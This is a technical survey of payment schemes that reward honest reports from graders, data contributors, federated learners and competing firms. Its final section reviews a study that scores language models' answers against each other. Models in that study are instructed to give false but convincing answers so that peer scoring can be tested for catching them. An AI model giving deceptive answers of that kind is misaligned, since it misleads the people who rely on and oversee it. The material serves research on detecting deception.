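Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that a buyer who can check some of the work should often drop peer scoring altogether. They first prove that no payment rule that works without the prior can guarantee that contributors earn the most by working honestly. If, for example, judgements of length agree in exactly the same pattern as judgements of quality, both must earn the same, because the buyer sees only the reports. Graders who report length then get the same pay without having to read the work.

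Spot checks avoid the problem because they compare each contributor with the truth instead of with other people. The buyer gets a trusted report on a random share $p$ of the tasks, rewards contributors who agree with it, and pays a flat amount for the other tasks. Honest work is worthwhile when

$$p \ge \frac{\text{cost of effort}}{\text{reward for honesty when checked} - \text{reward for the best shortcut when checked}}.$$

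In the balanced example, honest graders are right about 89% of the time and graders who follow length are right half the time. If the buyer pays a dollar for each correct answer on a checked task, honest graders earn 39 cents more per check on average. If honest grading takes 6 cents of effort per task, the buyer has to check about 15.5% of tasks to make it worthwhile. If the shortcut were right 70% of the time, the difference would fall to 19 cents and the buyer would have to check 32% of tasks. At these rates honesty is a dominant strategy, since no grader's pay depends on other graders. Gao and colleagues report that a peer-grading system built on this principle worked well over three years of a large class.

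Gao and colleagues prove that using peer scores instead of a flat payment on the unchecked tasks can't reduce the number of checks if the shortcut already pays better than honesty when effort is free and nobody checks. Suppose the buyer pays 40 cents per point of correlated agreement on the unchecked essays. The buyer then has to check 30% of essays before it pays better for everyone to be honest than for everyone to follow length, and 44% before following length stops being an equilibrium. Both rates are well above 15.5% because the peer score rewards the shortcut on every unchecked essay.

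Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reply that this result depends on three assumptions:

- The reward for passing a check is fixed. If the buyer doubled it to two dollars, the necessary rate would drop to about 8%, so the rate alone says little about how good a scheme is.
- Pay adds up task by task. Tournaments, which rank contributors and pay by rank, typically motivate more effort for the same money.
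- Contributors who make no effort all see the same cue. Without such a cue, their reports are just noise and earn little from peer scoring.

They concede that the last assumption is often realistic. For instance, people who rate AI models' answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true.

One proposed measure for comparing schemes is *spot-check equivalence*, the share of tasks that a buyer using only spot checks would have to check to motivate contributors equally well. A scheme that pays at random has a value of 0, and one as good as checking everything has a value of 1. If the buyer has ground truth for a test set, they can compute the measure from how closely scores track report quality. Without ground truth, the buyer can add random errors to one contributor's reports and see how far her score falls relative to the normal spread of scores.

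In one simulation, 50 contributors labelled 50 tasks each and put in 60% of full effort. Correlated agreement performed slightly worse than checking half of the tasks, and simple agreement pay performed better than checking 60%. But the simulated contributors reported whatever they saw and had no shared shortcut, so this result doesn't make agreement pay the better choice. The determinant score did poorly because it is very noisy. All the peer scores performed much worse when everyone made little effort.

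The dispute is partly about what the checks are for. Peer scores reduce the number of checks needed if the buyer only needs honesty to be an equilibrium. At 10 cents per point, correlated agreement alone pays 3 cents for 6 cents' worth of effort. Checking 8.4% of tasks makes up the difference as long as the other contributors are honest, whereas checks alone would have to cover 15.5%. Combining the two therefore makes sense when no low-effort cue earns a good peer score, or when the buyer has already subtracted the cue's effect; otherwise, spot checks alone are safer.

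Gao and colleagues describe a different combination, proposed by de Alfaro and others, that puts contributors into layers. It scores the top layer against trusted reports and each lower layer by peer prediction. If the incentives at the top are strong enough, honesty is the only equilibrium. The scheme requires all contributors to know which layer they are in.

### Contributors who compare their tasks

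A contributor who has seen several tasks can also use what she saw on one to improve her score on another. Zhang and Schoenebeck show that this can score higher than honest reporting under correlated agreement, even when everyone else is honest.

Suppose excellent, good and poor grades are equally common. A peer gives an excellent essay those three grades with probabilities 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20, and a good one with probabilities 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. Alice thinks the first essay is good and the second, which the buyer will use for the subtraction, is excellent. If she reports "good" for the first, she expects $0.36 - 0.32 = 0.04$ points. If she reports "poor", she expects $0.32 - 0.20 = 0.12$, because a peer is unlikely to call the second essay poor.

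Zhang and Schoenebeck solve this by shuffling each contributor's tasks and calculating the subtraction from a task that only the peer did. Alice then knows nothing about the second essay, so the subtraction is one third whatever she reports, and "good" is her best choice again. They also propose a new score, *matching agreement*, under which no combination of strategies scores higher than honesty, even if contributors look at all their tasks before reporting. Both results still assume that there are no cues contributors can pick up with little effort.

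### Contributors who differ systematically

Peer scores can also be too low for honest people who use a scale differently. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an online course with accurate graders, extreme graders who only use A and E, and contrarian graders who swap good and bad grades. An A from an extreme grader may mean the same as a B from an accurate one, but the two grades count as a disagreement if only exact matches are rewarded.

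The buyer could learn how the reports of each pair of graders are related, but 1,000 graders form almost 500,000 pairs. Agarwal and colleagues instead group contributors by how they report and learn the relationships between groups. With four groups, the buyer has to learn only ten relationships, including those within each group. In eight sets of crowdsourced labels, the error from grouping was small even with few groups.

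The groups only determine which reports count as agreeing. The peer still comes from the whole population, which avoids the mistake of choosing peers according to what contributors reported. The guarantee against coordinated reports holds approximately, and only if everyone else is equally likely to be a contributor's peer. Because the method learns that a contrarian's E corresponds to an A, it can also pay people who deliberately swap the answers, and the buyer has to translate their reports before using them.

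When a question has only two possible answers, grouping contributors is often unnecessary. Agarwal and colleagues expect ordinary correlated agreement to work as long as contributors' signals are positively correlated.

### When someone changes the thing being measured

Honest, careful contributors can all be wrong if someone has tampered with what they are observing. A landowner who sells carbon credits gets paid for carbon stored in the soil. Most models that estimate soil carbon from reflected light give higher readings for drier soil, so the landowner can earn more by drying the site before it is measured. Drawing a different peer doesn't help, because every sensor measures the same dried soil.

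Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, show when the reports can still reveal the manipulation. They model each sensor's reading as

$$\text{reading}_i = \theta + \alpha_i s + \text{noise},$$

where $\theta$ is the true amount of carbon, $s$ is the strength of the manipulation and $\alpha_i$ is the sensor's sensitivity to it. If two sensors both have a sensitivity of 1 and both read 30, the soil may contain 30 units of carbon, or 20 units and a manipulation of 10. Now suppose that the second sensor has a sensitivity of 0.2 and reads 22. Ignoring noise, the difference of 8 must equal $0.8s$, so the manipulation is 10 and the true value is 20.

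The theorem covers payment rules that use only the reports and never pay an honest landowner less for richer soil. Such a rule can deter the manipulation if and only if the sensors respond to the manipulation by different amounts.

Song and colleagues trained eight models on 37,280 European soil spectra and measured how strongly each responded to simulated moisture. The sensitivities ranged from 0.004 to 1. In simulations with these sensitivities, simple ways of combining the readings credited up to 57% too much carbon. Estimating carbon and manipulation together gave an average error of −1.3%.

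This protection makes individual estimates less accurate. Without manipulation, the joint estimate is off by 57% on a typical parcel, compared with 24% for a weighted average. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also catches a manipulation worth 20% of the true carbon value only 7.7% of the time. A buyer who prefers the weighted average can demand a deposit, but it has to be large. In one example, a landowner who would gain $483 by cheating must deposit $17,785.

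The moisture effects were simulated because no open dataset has wet and dry measurements of the same soils. A landowner might also find an intervention that affects all sensors almost equally. If the people who submit the readings all collude, they can add the same amount to every reading without being detected.

### What to check before using peer scores

1. **The contributor's signal affects her expected score.** It did not in the failed grading scheme from *Theorist Toolbox*, which a team of AI agents proposed and the project's built-in review rejected. A buyer can test for this by calculating the expected score of each possible report for two different signals. If the best report is the same for both, the score cannot reward honesty.
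2. **Someone else can observe what the buyer wants to know.** If only one expert can, use a spot check.
3. **No shortcut earns as much as the work.** Ask a few people to report from length, first impressions or an AI model's answer alone. Score their reports against each other and against careful ones, and allow for the effort they saved.
4. **The tasks look alike in advance.** If they visibly differ, make the subtraction within each type. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) models this case by giving each task its own signal probabilities.
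5. **Contributors receive their tasks in random order.** The proof for correlated agreement by Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues relies on this. The task used for the subtraction should be one that the contributor has not seen.
6. **Contributors use the answers in the same way.** If they don't, collect enough reports to group them first.
7. **The coalition share is below the threshold for the chosen score.** Count people who might follow the same cue as well as people who might make a pact.
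8. **Nobody who profits from the result can alter what contributors observe.** If somebody can, use instruments that respond differently to each feasible alteration.
9. **The buyer can afford the spot checks.** Calculate the rate from the cost of effort and the most accurate shortcut, and keep the choice of tasks secret until the reports are in.

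## Comparing datasets, preference labels and model updates

The payments described so far compare short answers, and two honest people will often give the same one. Two hospitals' patient records will never match, and neither will two trained models, so the buyer has to compare what the contributions imply. A hospital also has more ways to cheat than someone who reports "good" or "bad". It can copy records to look bigger, leave out inconvenient ones or make up new ones, and the buyer usually doesn't know how many it has.

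### Paying for a dataset by what it predicts

Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, introduced payments for whole datasets that need no test data. The buyer wants to learn a quantity $\theta$, such as the success rate of a treatment, and starts from a prior $p(\theta)$ that everyone accepts. From each dataset, the buyer calculates a posterior, meaning the updated probabilities of the possible values of $\theta$. If $D$ is one contributor's dataset and $D'$ is the pooled data of everyone else, the contributor's score is

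$$\ln \sum_\theta \frac{p(\theta\mid D)\,p(\theta\mid D')}{p(\theta)}.$$

The sum equals $p(D'\mid D)/p(D')$, the factor by which the contributor's data raise the probability of the others' data. The score is the logarithm of this factor, which applies the logarithmic rule to a forecast of the other datasets instead of a single report, so honesty is an equilibrium for the same reason as before. On average, the score equals the mutual information between the two datasets.

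Suppose a treatment works for either 70% or 30% of patients, and both rates are equally likely. A clinic treats ten patients and six recover. Between them, the other clinics have enough patients to settle the question almost completely. The clinic can then expect these scores:

| What the clinic submits | Implied probability of the 70% rate | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten records | 0.84 | 0.26 |
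| Every record twice | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Only the six recoveries | 0.99 | −0.10 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 |

Copying records and dropping failures both make the clinic's evidence look more conclusive than it is, and the logarithmic rule penalises overconfidence.

The clinic could still invent one recovery and one failure without losing money, because together they leave the posterior on $\theta$ unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore guarantee a loss only for lies that change the posterior, and only when the other clinics' data are informative enough. That condition is usually easy to meet. For example, to distinguish 20 possible success rates, the other clinics need only 19 patients in total.

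A direct calculation shows that the payment penalizes a false average when the data follow a normal distribution with known variance, although the paper says it may miss one. Suppose the prior for the average has mean 0 and variance 1, each reading has an error with variance 1, and a contributor's only reading is 1. Her honest report implies a forecast of 0.5 for a peer's reading. If she reports 2 instead, the implied forecast is 1.0 and her expected score falls by 0.08. The difficulty with normal data is that the score has no upper or lower limit, so the buyer cannot scale it to fit a fixed budget.

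The method rests on three assumptions:

- The datasets are related only through $\theta$. Two clinics that share patients or use the same faulty instrument violate this.
- The buyer can calculate the posteriors, which requires a correct model of how the data arise.
- Each contributor can submit only one dataset.

The last assumption matters because the buyer rescales the scores so that nobody owes money. An uninformative dataset then earns a positive amount, so someone with no data can collect that amount once for every fake account they create. For buyers who collect data repeatedly, Chen and colleagues offer a second version that pays for each day's data a day later. It compares a contributor's data with the others' data from the same day and the next day, much as correlated agreement compares shared and unrelated tasks. Its payments stay within fixed limits whatever the distribution.

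### Detecting fabricated data

Paying contributors more the closer their data are to everyone else's can reward fabrication. The buyer could measure closeness with a two-sample test, a statistical measure of how different two datasets are and an obvious way to detect made-up data. Suppose contributors test machine parts, and everyone initially thinks that pass rates near one half are more likely than extreme ones (formally, a Beta(2,2) prior). A contributor tests two parts and both pass. Her best estimate of the pass rate is now 67%, but the pass rate in her data is 100%. If the others have plenty of data, she can expect a squared difference of 0.143 between her pass rate and theirs. Adding one invented failure lowers the pass rate in her data to 67% and the expected squared difference to 0.032.

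Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, solve this by having the buyer make the adjustment for her. For data that consist of single numbers, the steps are:

1. Pool everyone else's data and draw one point at random.
2. Calculate what share of the remaining pool lies at or below that point.
3. Forecast this share from the prior and the contributor's own data.
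4. Charge the contributor the squared error of the forecast.

A contributor cannot improve on the buyer's forecast from her true data, whichever point the buyer draws. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium for any distribution, which removes the main restriction of the 2020 method. Honest contributors also do strictly better by submitting more data, as long as the buyer can still learn from it. For continuous data, the expected loss is at most $\frac16\left(\frac1n+\frac1N\right)$, where $n$ is the size of the contributor's dataset and $N$ the size of the remaining pool. With 10,000 points in the pool, this bound is 0.0017 for a contributor with 100 points and 0.0002 for one with 1,000.

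For text and images, the buyer first uses a pretrained model to turn each item into a list of numbers, then averages the losses over the list. Few buyers can write down a prior for such data, so Clinton and colleagues also give a version without one. It replaces the forecast with the share observed in the contributor's own data, topped up with some of the others' data. Honesty is then only approximately best. If the buyer adds $w$ points to the contributor's $n$ and compares them with $N$ others, she can gain at most

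$$\frac14\left(\frac{1}{n+w}+\frac1N\right)$$

by lying.

This bound shrinks as the data grow, but it is weaker than it looks because it is also the most that an honest contributor can expect to lose. Losses are never negative, so she could not gain more than that by misreporting anyway. Suppose a contributor has 100 points and the buyer splits the others' data into 4,950 points for topping up and 5,050 for comparison. The bound is 0.0001, about 150 times the 0.0000007 that she gains by submitting her honest data instead of nothing. In the example with two machine parts, inventing the failure still cuts the contributor's expected loss from 0.071 to 0.013 if the buyer does not top up her data.

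The case for this version therefore depends on experiments. Clinton and colleagues had one contributor double her dataset with machine-made imitations of her own items, while everyone else was honest:

| Genuine items | Average loss when honest | Average loss with imitations added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 written questions | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| 2,500 written questions | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 flower photographs | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |

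Standard two-sample tests also penalised these imitations. In simulations with simple numerical data, however, each test favoured honesty less reliably, and some rewarded fabrication. The imitations came from a small language model (Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters) and a small image generator. Current models would presumably produce imitations that are harder to detect.

### Paying for pairwise comparisons

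Companies that train language models often ask people which of two answers is better. Correlated agreement doesn't fit this kind of data well because it treats tasks as interchangeable and unrelated, but comparisons can be related. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, A probably beats C too.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this connection to set the payment. Suppose Alice reports that she prefers answer A to answer B. The buyer picks a third answer, C, and finds one peer who compared C with B and another who compared C with A. Alice gains 2 points if the first peer preferred C to B, and loses 2 points if the second preferred C to A. If she instead reports that she prefers B, she gains 2 points if the first peer preferred B to C, and loses 2 points if the second preferred A to C.

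If A is better than B, a third answer, C, is more likely to beat B than to beat A. When all rankings are equally likely and everyone judges accurately, C beats B two thirds of the time and A one third of the time. Alice then earns an average of 0.67 points if she is honest, loses an average of 0.67 if she lies, and averages zero if she answers at random. As usual, a relabelling earns as much as honesty, and groups whose members use different strategies might earn more.

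The payment uses two peers, whom the buyer must choose by which pair they compared. The buyer can draw at random from the people who compared the right pairs, and averaging over several draws again makes the payment vary less. Each contributor needs to judge only one pair, but the buyer may have to collect up to six times as many comparisons as the ranking requires.

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the payment on sushi rankings from 249 people, using 100 random draws for each person. Over 75% of people received a positive payment for reporting their real preferences, compared with about half when everyone answered at random. However, the sample was a fairly uniform group (women aged 30 to 49, mostly from the same part of Japan), chosen to avoid large differences in taste. When tastes are polarised, honesty may no longer be the best response. For example, someone who buys phones for their new technology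 may do better by lying if both her peers care mainly about price.

A shared shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer, is also a problem here because it produces consistent rankings. Contributors who all use this shortcut agree perfectly and average 0.67 points, while honest contributors who judge each pair correctly 90% of the time average 0.43.

### Scoring models and updates

In *federated learning*, participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant trains the current model on her own data and sends an update to a server, which averages the updates into a new model. The server never sees the data, so a participant can send random numbers and still receive the finished model.

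Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, score complete classifiers. The buyer, who has images but no labels, runs each contributor's classifier on the images, picks another classifier at random as its peer, and applies correlated agreement to the two sets of labels. Because a classifier can label thousands of images with little computation, the score is much less noisy than it would be for a person who labels ten.

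Liu and Wei prove that, with two classes, more accurate classifiers score higher if both classes are equally common, honest classifiers agree more often than chance, and their errors are independent given the true label. Without these conditions, the score may not favour accuracy. The independence assumption is doubtful for classifiers that learned from similar data.

The random draw also limits how many adversaries the method can handle. If honest classifiers misclassify 10% of each class and adversaries can submit perfectly reversed labels, honest reporting remains the best response as long as adversaries make up less than 44% of the population. In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, scores mostly fell as a contributor changed more of her classifier's labels. With 30% adversaries, scores still fell steadily on the digits but became erratic on the photographs, where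 the classifiers were only 62% and 77% accurate.

*Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) also scores participants without test images. It treats each of the model's parameters as a task and a participant's change to that parameter as her report. The server rounds the changes to a few levels, draws several random peers for each participant, and estimates from the updates which levels tend to occur together. It can then use the scores to decide how much weight to give each update.

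In the digit experiment, 20 participants took part in each round and the server compared each of them with five peers. Participants who sent random updates received almost no weight when they made up no more than 20% of the total, whereas ordinary averaging gave them 5% each. When they made up half, their weight rose because many of their peers were also sending noise. When everyone was honest, the method's accuracy was 94.2%, slightly below the 94.6% for ordinary averaging.

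The guarantee assumes that the changes to different parameters are independent and follow the same distribution. Lv and colleagues tested this on randomly chosen parameters and found no significant dependence or difference in distribution. This is weak evidence for a network with many thousands of parameters.

When the correlations are estimated from the updates, a participant who reverses the sign of every change can also receive full pay, like the contrarian graders. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues confirmed this experimentally in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), and the sign-flipper also damaged the shared model. They return to the simplest form of correlated agreement, in which only identical signs count. Under that rule, the same participant earned less than the others.

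With two possible reports, this version requires honest participants to be right more than half the time and to outnumber the rest. It also takes much less computation, because the server compares each participant with a few random peers instead of analysing every pair. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of peers, so using 16 peers instead of one cuts it to a quarter. Witt and colleagues applied this version to fine-tuning language models and inspecting circuit boards.

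### Competitors who gain from each other's errors

So far, a participant's only reason to cheat has been to save effort, protect her privacy or collect a payment. Firms that compete for the same customers have another reason, since each benefits when its rivals' models are poor. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) models this with $N$ firms that want to estimate an average. Each firm sends its own estimate to a server, which publishes the mean. A firm's payoff is its rivals' average squared error minus $\lambda$ times its own squared error, so a high $\lambda$ means it cares more about its own accuracy than about harming others.

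A firm that adds random noise to its estimate can subtract that noise from the published mean. Its own result stays accurate, while noise with variance $\alpha^2$ adds $\alpha^2/N^2$ to the squared error of every rival that relies fully on the mean. Rivals can give the mean less weight, but unless they ignore it, the firm always gains by adding more noise. The game therefore has no equilibrium with finite distortion, and collaboration becomes useless.

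Dorner and colleagues restore honesty with a penalty. Each firm pays $C$ times the squared distance between its estimate and the mean of all the estimates, and the server divides the payment among the other firms. For a firm that adds noise, this has three effects:

- It gains up to $\alpha^2/N^2$ from its rivals' larger errors.
- It pays an extra $C\alpha^2(N-1)^2/N^2$ in penalties.
- It gets back $C\alpha^2/N^2$, because its noise also moves the mean away from the rivals' estimates and raises their penalties.

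Noise is unprofitable when the second amount is larger than the other two combined, which means

$$C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2-1}.$$

With ten firms, $C$ only has to exceed 1/80. Honest firms pay nothing on average, and joining is worthwhile for any firm with $\lambda$ above about 0.12, provided the others join and are honest.

If the firms cannot pay each other, the server can punish suspicious firms by sending them a noisier result. This works only if every firm uses the result at least to some extent, since noise does not hurt a firm that ignores it. The original paper omitted this condition, and Dorner and colleagues noticed the omission when they used a language model to help translate their proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

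For models trained over many rounds, a similar penalty lets the server keep the noise arbitrarily small. The proof covers only noise that averages to zero and whose size the firms choose in advance. To test the penalty on neural networks, the researchers trained one to recognise handwriting and another to classify the sentiment of tweets. A third of the participants added noise. They benefited from this when there was no penalty, but with a large enough penalty their best choice was to add almost none. In the handwriting experiment, heavy noise raised the model's error measure by 0.042. When the penalty rate was four times a rate that already deterred such noise, 90% of honest participants had an average penalty below 0.006. Noise did more damage to the tweet classifier, which therefore needed higher penalties.

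The later paper *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) examines whether competing firms will truthfully report how much data they have. In its model, a central pool gives each firm some of the others' data. If each additional data point improves precision less than the last, one sharing rule makes truthfully reporting the amount a dominant strategy. The result concerns the size of the datasets, not false values in them.

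### One peer, several peers or the whole pool

These methods differ in what they compare a contribution with:

| What the buyer pays for | Comparison | Effect on the incentive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Datasets, by prediction | Pooled data of all others | Little noise, but large datasets dominate the comparison |
| Datasets, by two-sample loss | One random data point and the rest of the pool | Honesty is best at every point if the prior is known; large datasets dominate |
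| Pairwise comparisons | Two peers who judged related pairs | Honesty is best only for suitable pairs; averaging reduces noise |
| Classifiers | One random classifier | Honesty is best on average over the draw; many images reduce noise |
| Model updates | Several random participants | Same average score as with one peer, with less noise |
| Competitors' estimates | Mean of all estimates, including the firm's own | Every distortion costs something; including the firm's own estimate slightly shrinks the penalty |

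A buyer who pools data should measure a coalition by its share of the data rather than its share of the contributors. When each contributor is scored against a random peer, ten colluders among 100 have a coalition share of only 0.09. But if those ten submit 60% of the data, they supply most of the pool that the buyer uses to judge everyone else. Colluders can reach that share by copying or inventing records, so the buyer should limit how much any one contributor can add to the comparison.

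### When more data leads to the truth

A buyer who collects data usually wants *consistency*, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as contributions accumulate. A coalition that makes up a fixed share of contributors prevents this. Suppose the buyer takes the mean of readings with a standard deviation of 1, and 20% of contributors add 1 to theirs:

| Contributions | Typical sampling error | Error from the coalition |
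| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

After 25 contributions, the coalition's error is larger than the sampling error, and more data does not reduce it. A buyer with 10,000 contributions would do about as well with 25 readings from someone she trusts. Using the median instead of the mean hardly helps, since the median is still off by about 0.18 if the readings follow a normal distribution. The median does protect against bigger lies. If the coalition adds 10, the mean is off by 2 and the median by only 0.32.

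The error approaches zero only if the coalition's share of contributors does. To keep this error below the sampling error in this example, the coalition must have fewer members than the square root of the number of contributors. That means fewer than 100 colluders among 10,000 contributors, or fewer than 1,000 among a million.

Payments can help if the people who would distort their data respond to money. Under the 2020 dataset payment, every contributor's reported data imply the right posterior in equilibrium. Chen, Shen and Zheng prove that the posterior from all the reported data together is then also right. The buyer's estimate is thus as good as with honest data, and it converges if the model is correct and the data can distinguish the possible values of $\theta$. The two-sample loss of Clinton and colleagues gives the buyer honest data in equilibrium if the prior is correct. Without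 a prior, their approximate guarantee is not enough to show that the estimate converges.

Under the penalty for competitors, the squared error in the honest equilibrium shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Nn}+\frac{\sigma_\star^2}{N},$$

where $n$ is the number of data points per firm, $\sigma^2$ is the variance within each firm's data and $\sigma_\star^2$ is the variance between the firms' true averages. If these averages differ with a standard deviation of 1, an estimate from 25 firms will typically be off by 0.2, however much data each firm collects. The buyer needs more firms, not just more data. In training over many rounds, even a fixed amount of random noise from every participant averages out in the long run. A shift in a common direction does not, and the proof for that setting excludes such shifts.

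None of these results helps against a fixed group that ignores the payments, for instance because someone outside is paying it more. Peer payments can increase the damage. Suppose pay depends only on the squared distance from the average of the others' reports, and 20% of contributors always add 1. An honest contributor who knows this earns more by adding 0.2 to her own reading. If all the honest contributors do so, the average shift rises to 0.36, and they then earn more by adding 0.36. If they keep adjusting, everyone ends up adding 1. With a flat fee, the estimate would have been off by only 0.2.

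### Fair pay for useful data

Even when everyone is honest, payments based on comparing contributors with each other may not match what their data are worth. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, point out that the 2020 dataset payment scores each source against the other sources' data, so equally useful data can earn different amounts. Suppose two clinics have 10 patients each and a hospital has 1,000. If one of the clinics submits ten records, the buyer scores them against 1,010 other patients. If the hospital submitted the same ten records, the buyer would score them against only 20.

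When there are only two sources, both earn the same score, because the score measures how much their datasets reveal about each other, which is the same in both directions. A clinic with 10 patients therefore earns as much as a hospital with 1,000. A small, uninformative dataset can also hold down what a large one earns, because it contains little for the large one to predict.

Sim and colleagues propose using a trusted validation set that the sources cannot see. The buyer measures how much each combination of datasets improves prediction of the validation data, then pays each source its *Shapley value*, which is the improvement from adding its data, averaged over every order in which the sources could join. Suppose the clinic's data alone improve prediction by 2, the hospital's alone by 6, and both together by 7. The clinic adds 2 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so it receives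 1.5. The hospital adds 6 if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, so it receives 5.5.

Honesty is an equilibrium if all sources accept the same statistical model and the validation set fits that model. In experiments with three sources, one source tried sharing only half its data, adding noise to the outputs or the inputs, submitting three copies of its data, and injecting mislabelled synthetic data. Honesty earned it the highest Shapley value on every dataset. When the researchers added enough noise to the validation set, some dishonest strategies did better than honesty. A cap on payments can also weaken the incentive. In one test, submitting three copies reached the cap and paid as much as honesty.

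The validation set must stay secret, because a source that knew its contents could discard any data that don't help predict it. It must also be representative, or the buyer will pay for data that suit the validation set instead of the real task. Calculating exact Shapley values for $n$ sources means evaluating $2^n$ combinations, which is manageable for a few hospitals, but larger groups require sampling.

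If the buyer has no trusted data, Sim and colleagues suggest setting aside part of each source's data for validation and calculating Shapley values on each part. A source's pay must leave out the values calculated on its own part, since it could otherwise raise its pay by making the rest of its data predict that part well. This brings back some of the unfairness, because two sources are no longer scored on exactly the same validation data. Using the sources' data for validation also lets a dishonest source lower the pay of honest ones. When one source injected mislabelled data in the experiments, its pay fell, but so did the pay of the other two sources, because their honest data were worse at predicting its false records.

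## Scoring the answers of AI models against one another

Answers from language models are often as hard to check as datasets, and two honest answers rarely use the same words. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (January 2026) uses another language model to compare the answers, then uses the resulting scores to rank and train models.

### Predicting one answer from another

The method gives models three roles:

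- The *source* is the model that receives the score, like the contributor in earlier schemes.
- The *target* is its peer, another model that answered the same question.
- The *expert* is a separate model, often much smaller, that estimates how likely the target's answer is.

The expert makes one estimate without the source's answer and one with it. The source's score is the increase in log-probability:

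$$\log \Pr(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})-\log \Pr(\text{target's answer}).$$

For the estimate with the source's answer, a program shows the expert three earlier questions with both models' answers, then the new question with the source's answer. The program then records the probability that the expert assigns to the target's actual text, so the expert doesn't have to judge which answer is right.

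For example, four models name the capital of Australia, and each says either Canberra or Sydney. The expert starts at 50% for each city. After seeing one model's answer, it expects the next model to agree with probability 0.8. A match earns the source $\ln(0.8/0.5)\approx0.47$, and a mismatch earns $\ln(0.2/0.5)\approx-0.92$. Each model's average over the other three is:

| Answers | Score for saying Canberra | Score for saying Sydney |
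| --- | --- | --- |
| Three Canberra, one Sydney | 0.01 | −0.92 |
| Two Canberra, two Sydney | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| One Canberra, three Sydney | −0.92 | 0.01 |

So far, this scoring only rewards agreement with the majority. But if the expert initially gives the correct answer a low probability, a match on that answer scores higher, as in the peer truth serum. Suppose the expert gives Canberra a probability of 25% at first, and 70% after seeing one model give that answer. A match on Canberra now scores 1.03, and a match on Sydney only 0.18. If two models answer Canberra and two answer Sydney, those that answer Canberra average −0.27 and those that answer Sydney average −0.55.

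The method compares every model with every other instead of drawing one peer for each. This removes the noise of the draw without changing the average incentive. It does not weaken a coalition, because the fraction of a member's comparisons that are with fellow members equals the probability of drawing one as a peer. The method also takes more computation, since ten models require 90 comparisons per question for each expert instead of ten. Scoring two models with 8 billion parameters on 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours of processor time with a 7-billion-parameter expert. Having a model of that size judge one model's answers directly took 10 to 30 hours.

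The published algorithm also compares each answer with itself, which the proof does not include. It is better to skip this comparison, because an expert that has just seen an answer can easily predict that same answer, whatever its quality.

### What the theorems assume

The first theorem applies when all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how the models' answers are related. Honest answers are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The experts have a reason to be honest too, because the logarithmic rule scores their probabilities. An honest answer is the model's own answer, whether or not it is true.

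Models with different training will not share the same beliefs, so a second theorem lets the beliefs differ. It requires that they come from the same population of possible beliefs and that there are enough participants and experts. A model can then gain at most $\epsilon$ by deviating alone, except with probability $\delta$, if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

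$$16K\,\ln\!\left(K+\frac{a}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $a$ is the number of possible answers and $K=(r+d)/\epsilon$, where $r$ limits how much one answer can reveal about another and $d$ limits how far beliefs can differ. With $r+d=2$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and four possible answers, $K$ is 20 and the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. The proof divides by $\epsilon^2$ instead of $\epsilon$, which would require even more. The main experiments used a handful of participants and usually one expert, so the theorem does little to explain why they worked.

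If the expert follows Bayes' rule, swapping the source and the target does not change the score, so when there are only two participants, both earn the same score. But in tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of a model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The difference must come from the self-comparisons or from experts that do not follow Bayes' rule, neither of which the theorems cover.

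### Tests with deceptive answers

The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. The researchers created deceptive participants by telling models to give false but convincing answers. They compared peer scores with the simpler method of having a model rate each answer from 1 to 10. Models that rated answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer scores could still identify deceptive answers when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and did so more reliably with more participants.

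The paper explains the advantage of a small expert by comparing it to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone hardly needs an informant, but one who cannot will depend on the informant's testimony, so an honest informant helps more and a dishonest one does more damage. The advantage has a downside, though. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, large experts gave misleading scores:

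| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Correlation of peer score with correctness | Correlation of direct judgement with correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations on single answers tend to be low because an answer is either right or wrong. When the researchers averaged by subject, the correlation rose to 0.50. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, near zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A buyer should therefore test the expert on some questions from the same subject with known answers, as the paper also recommends.

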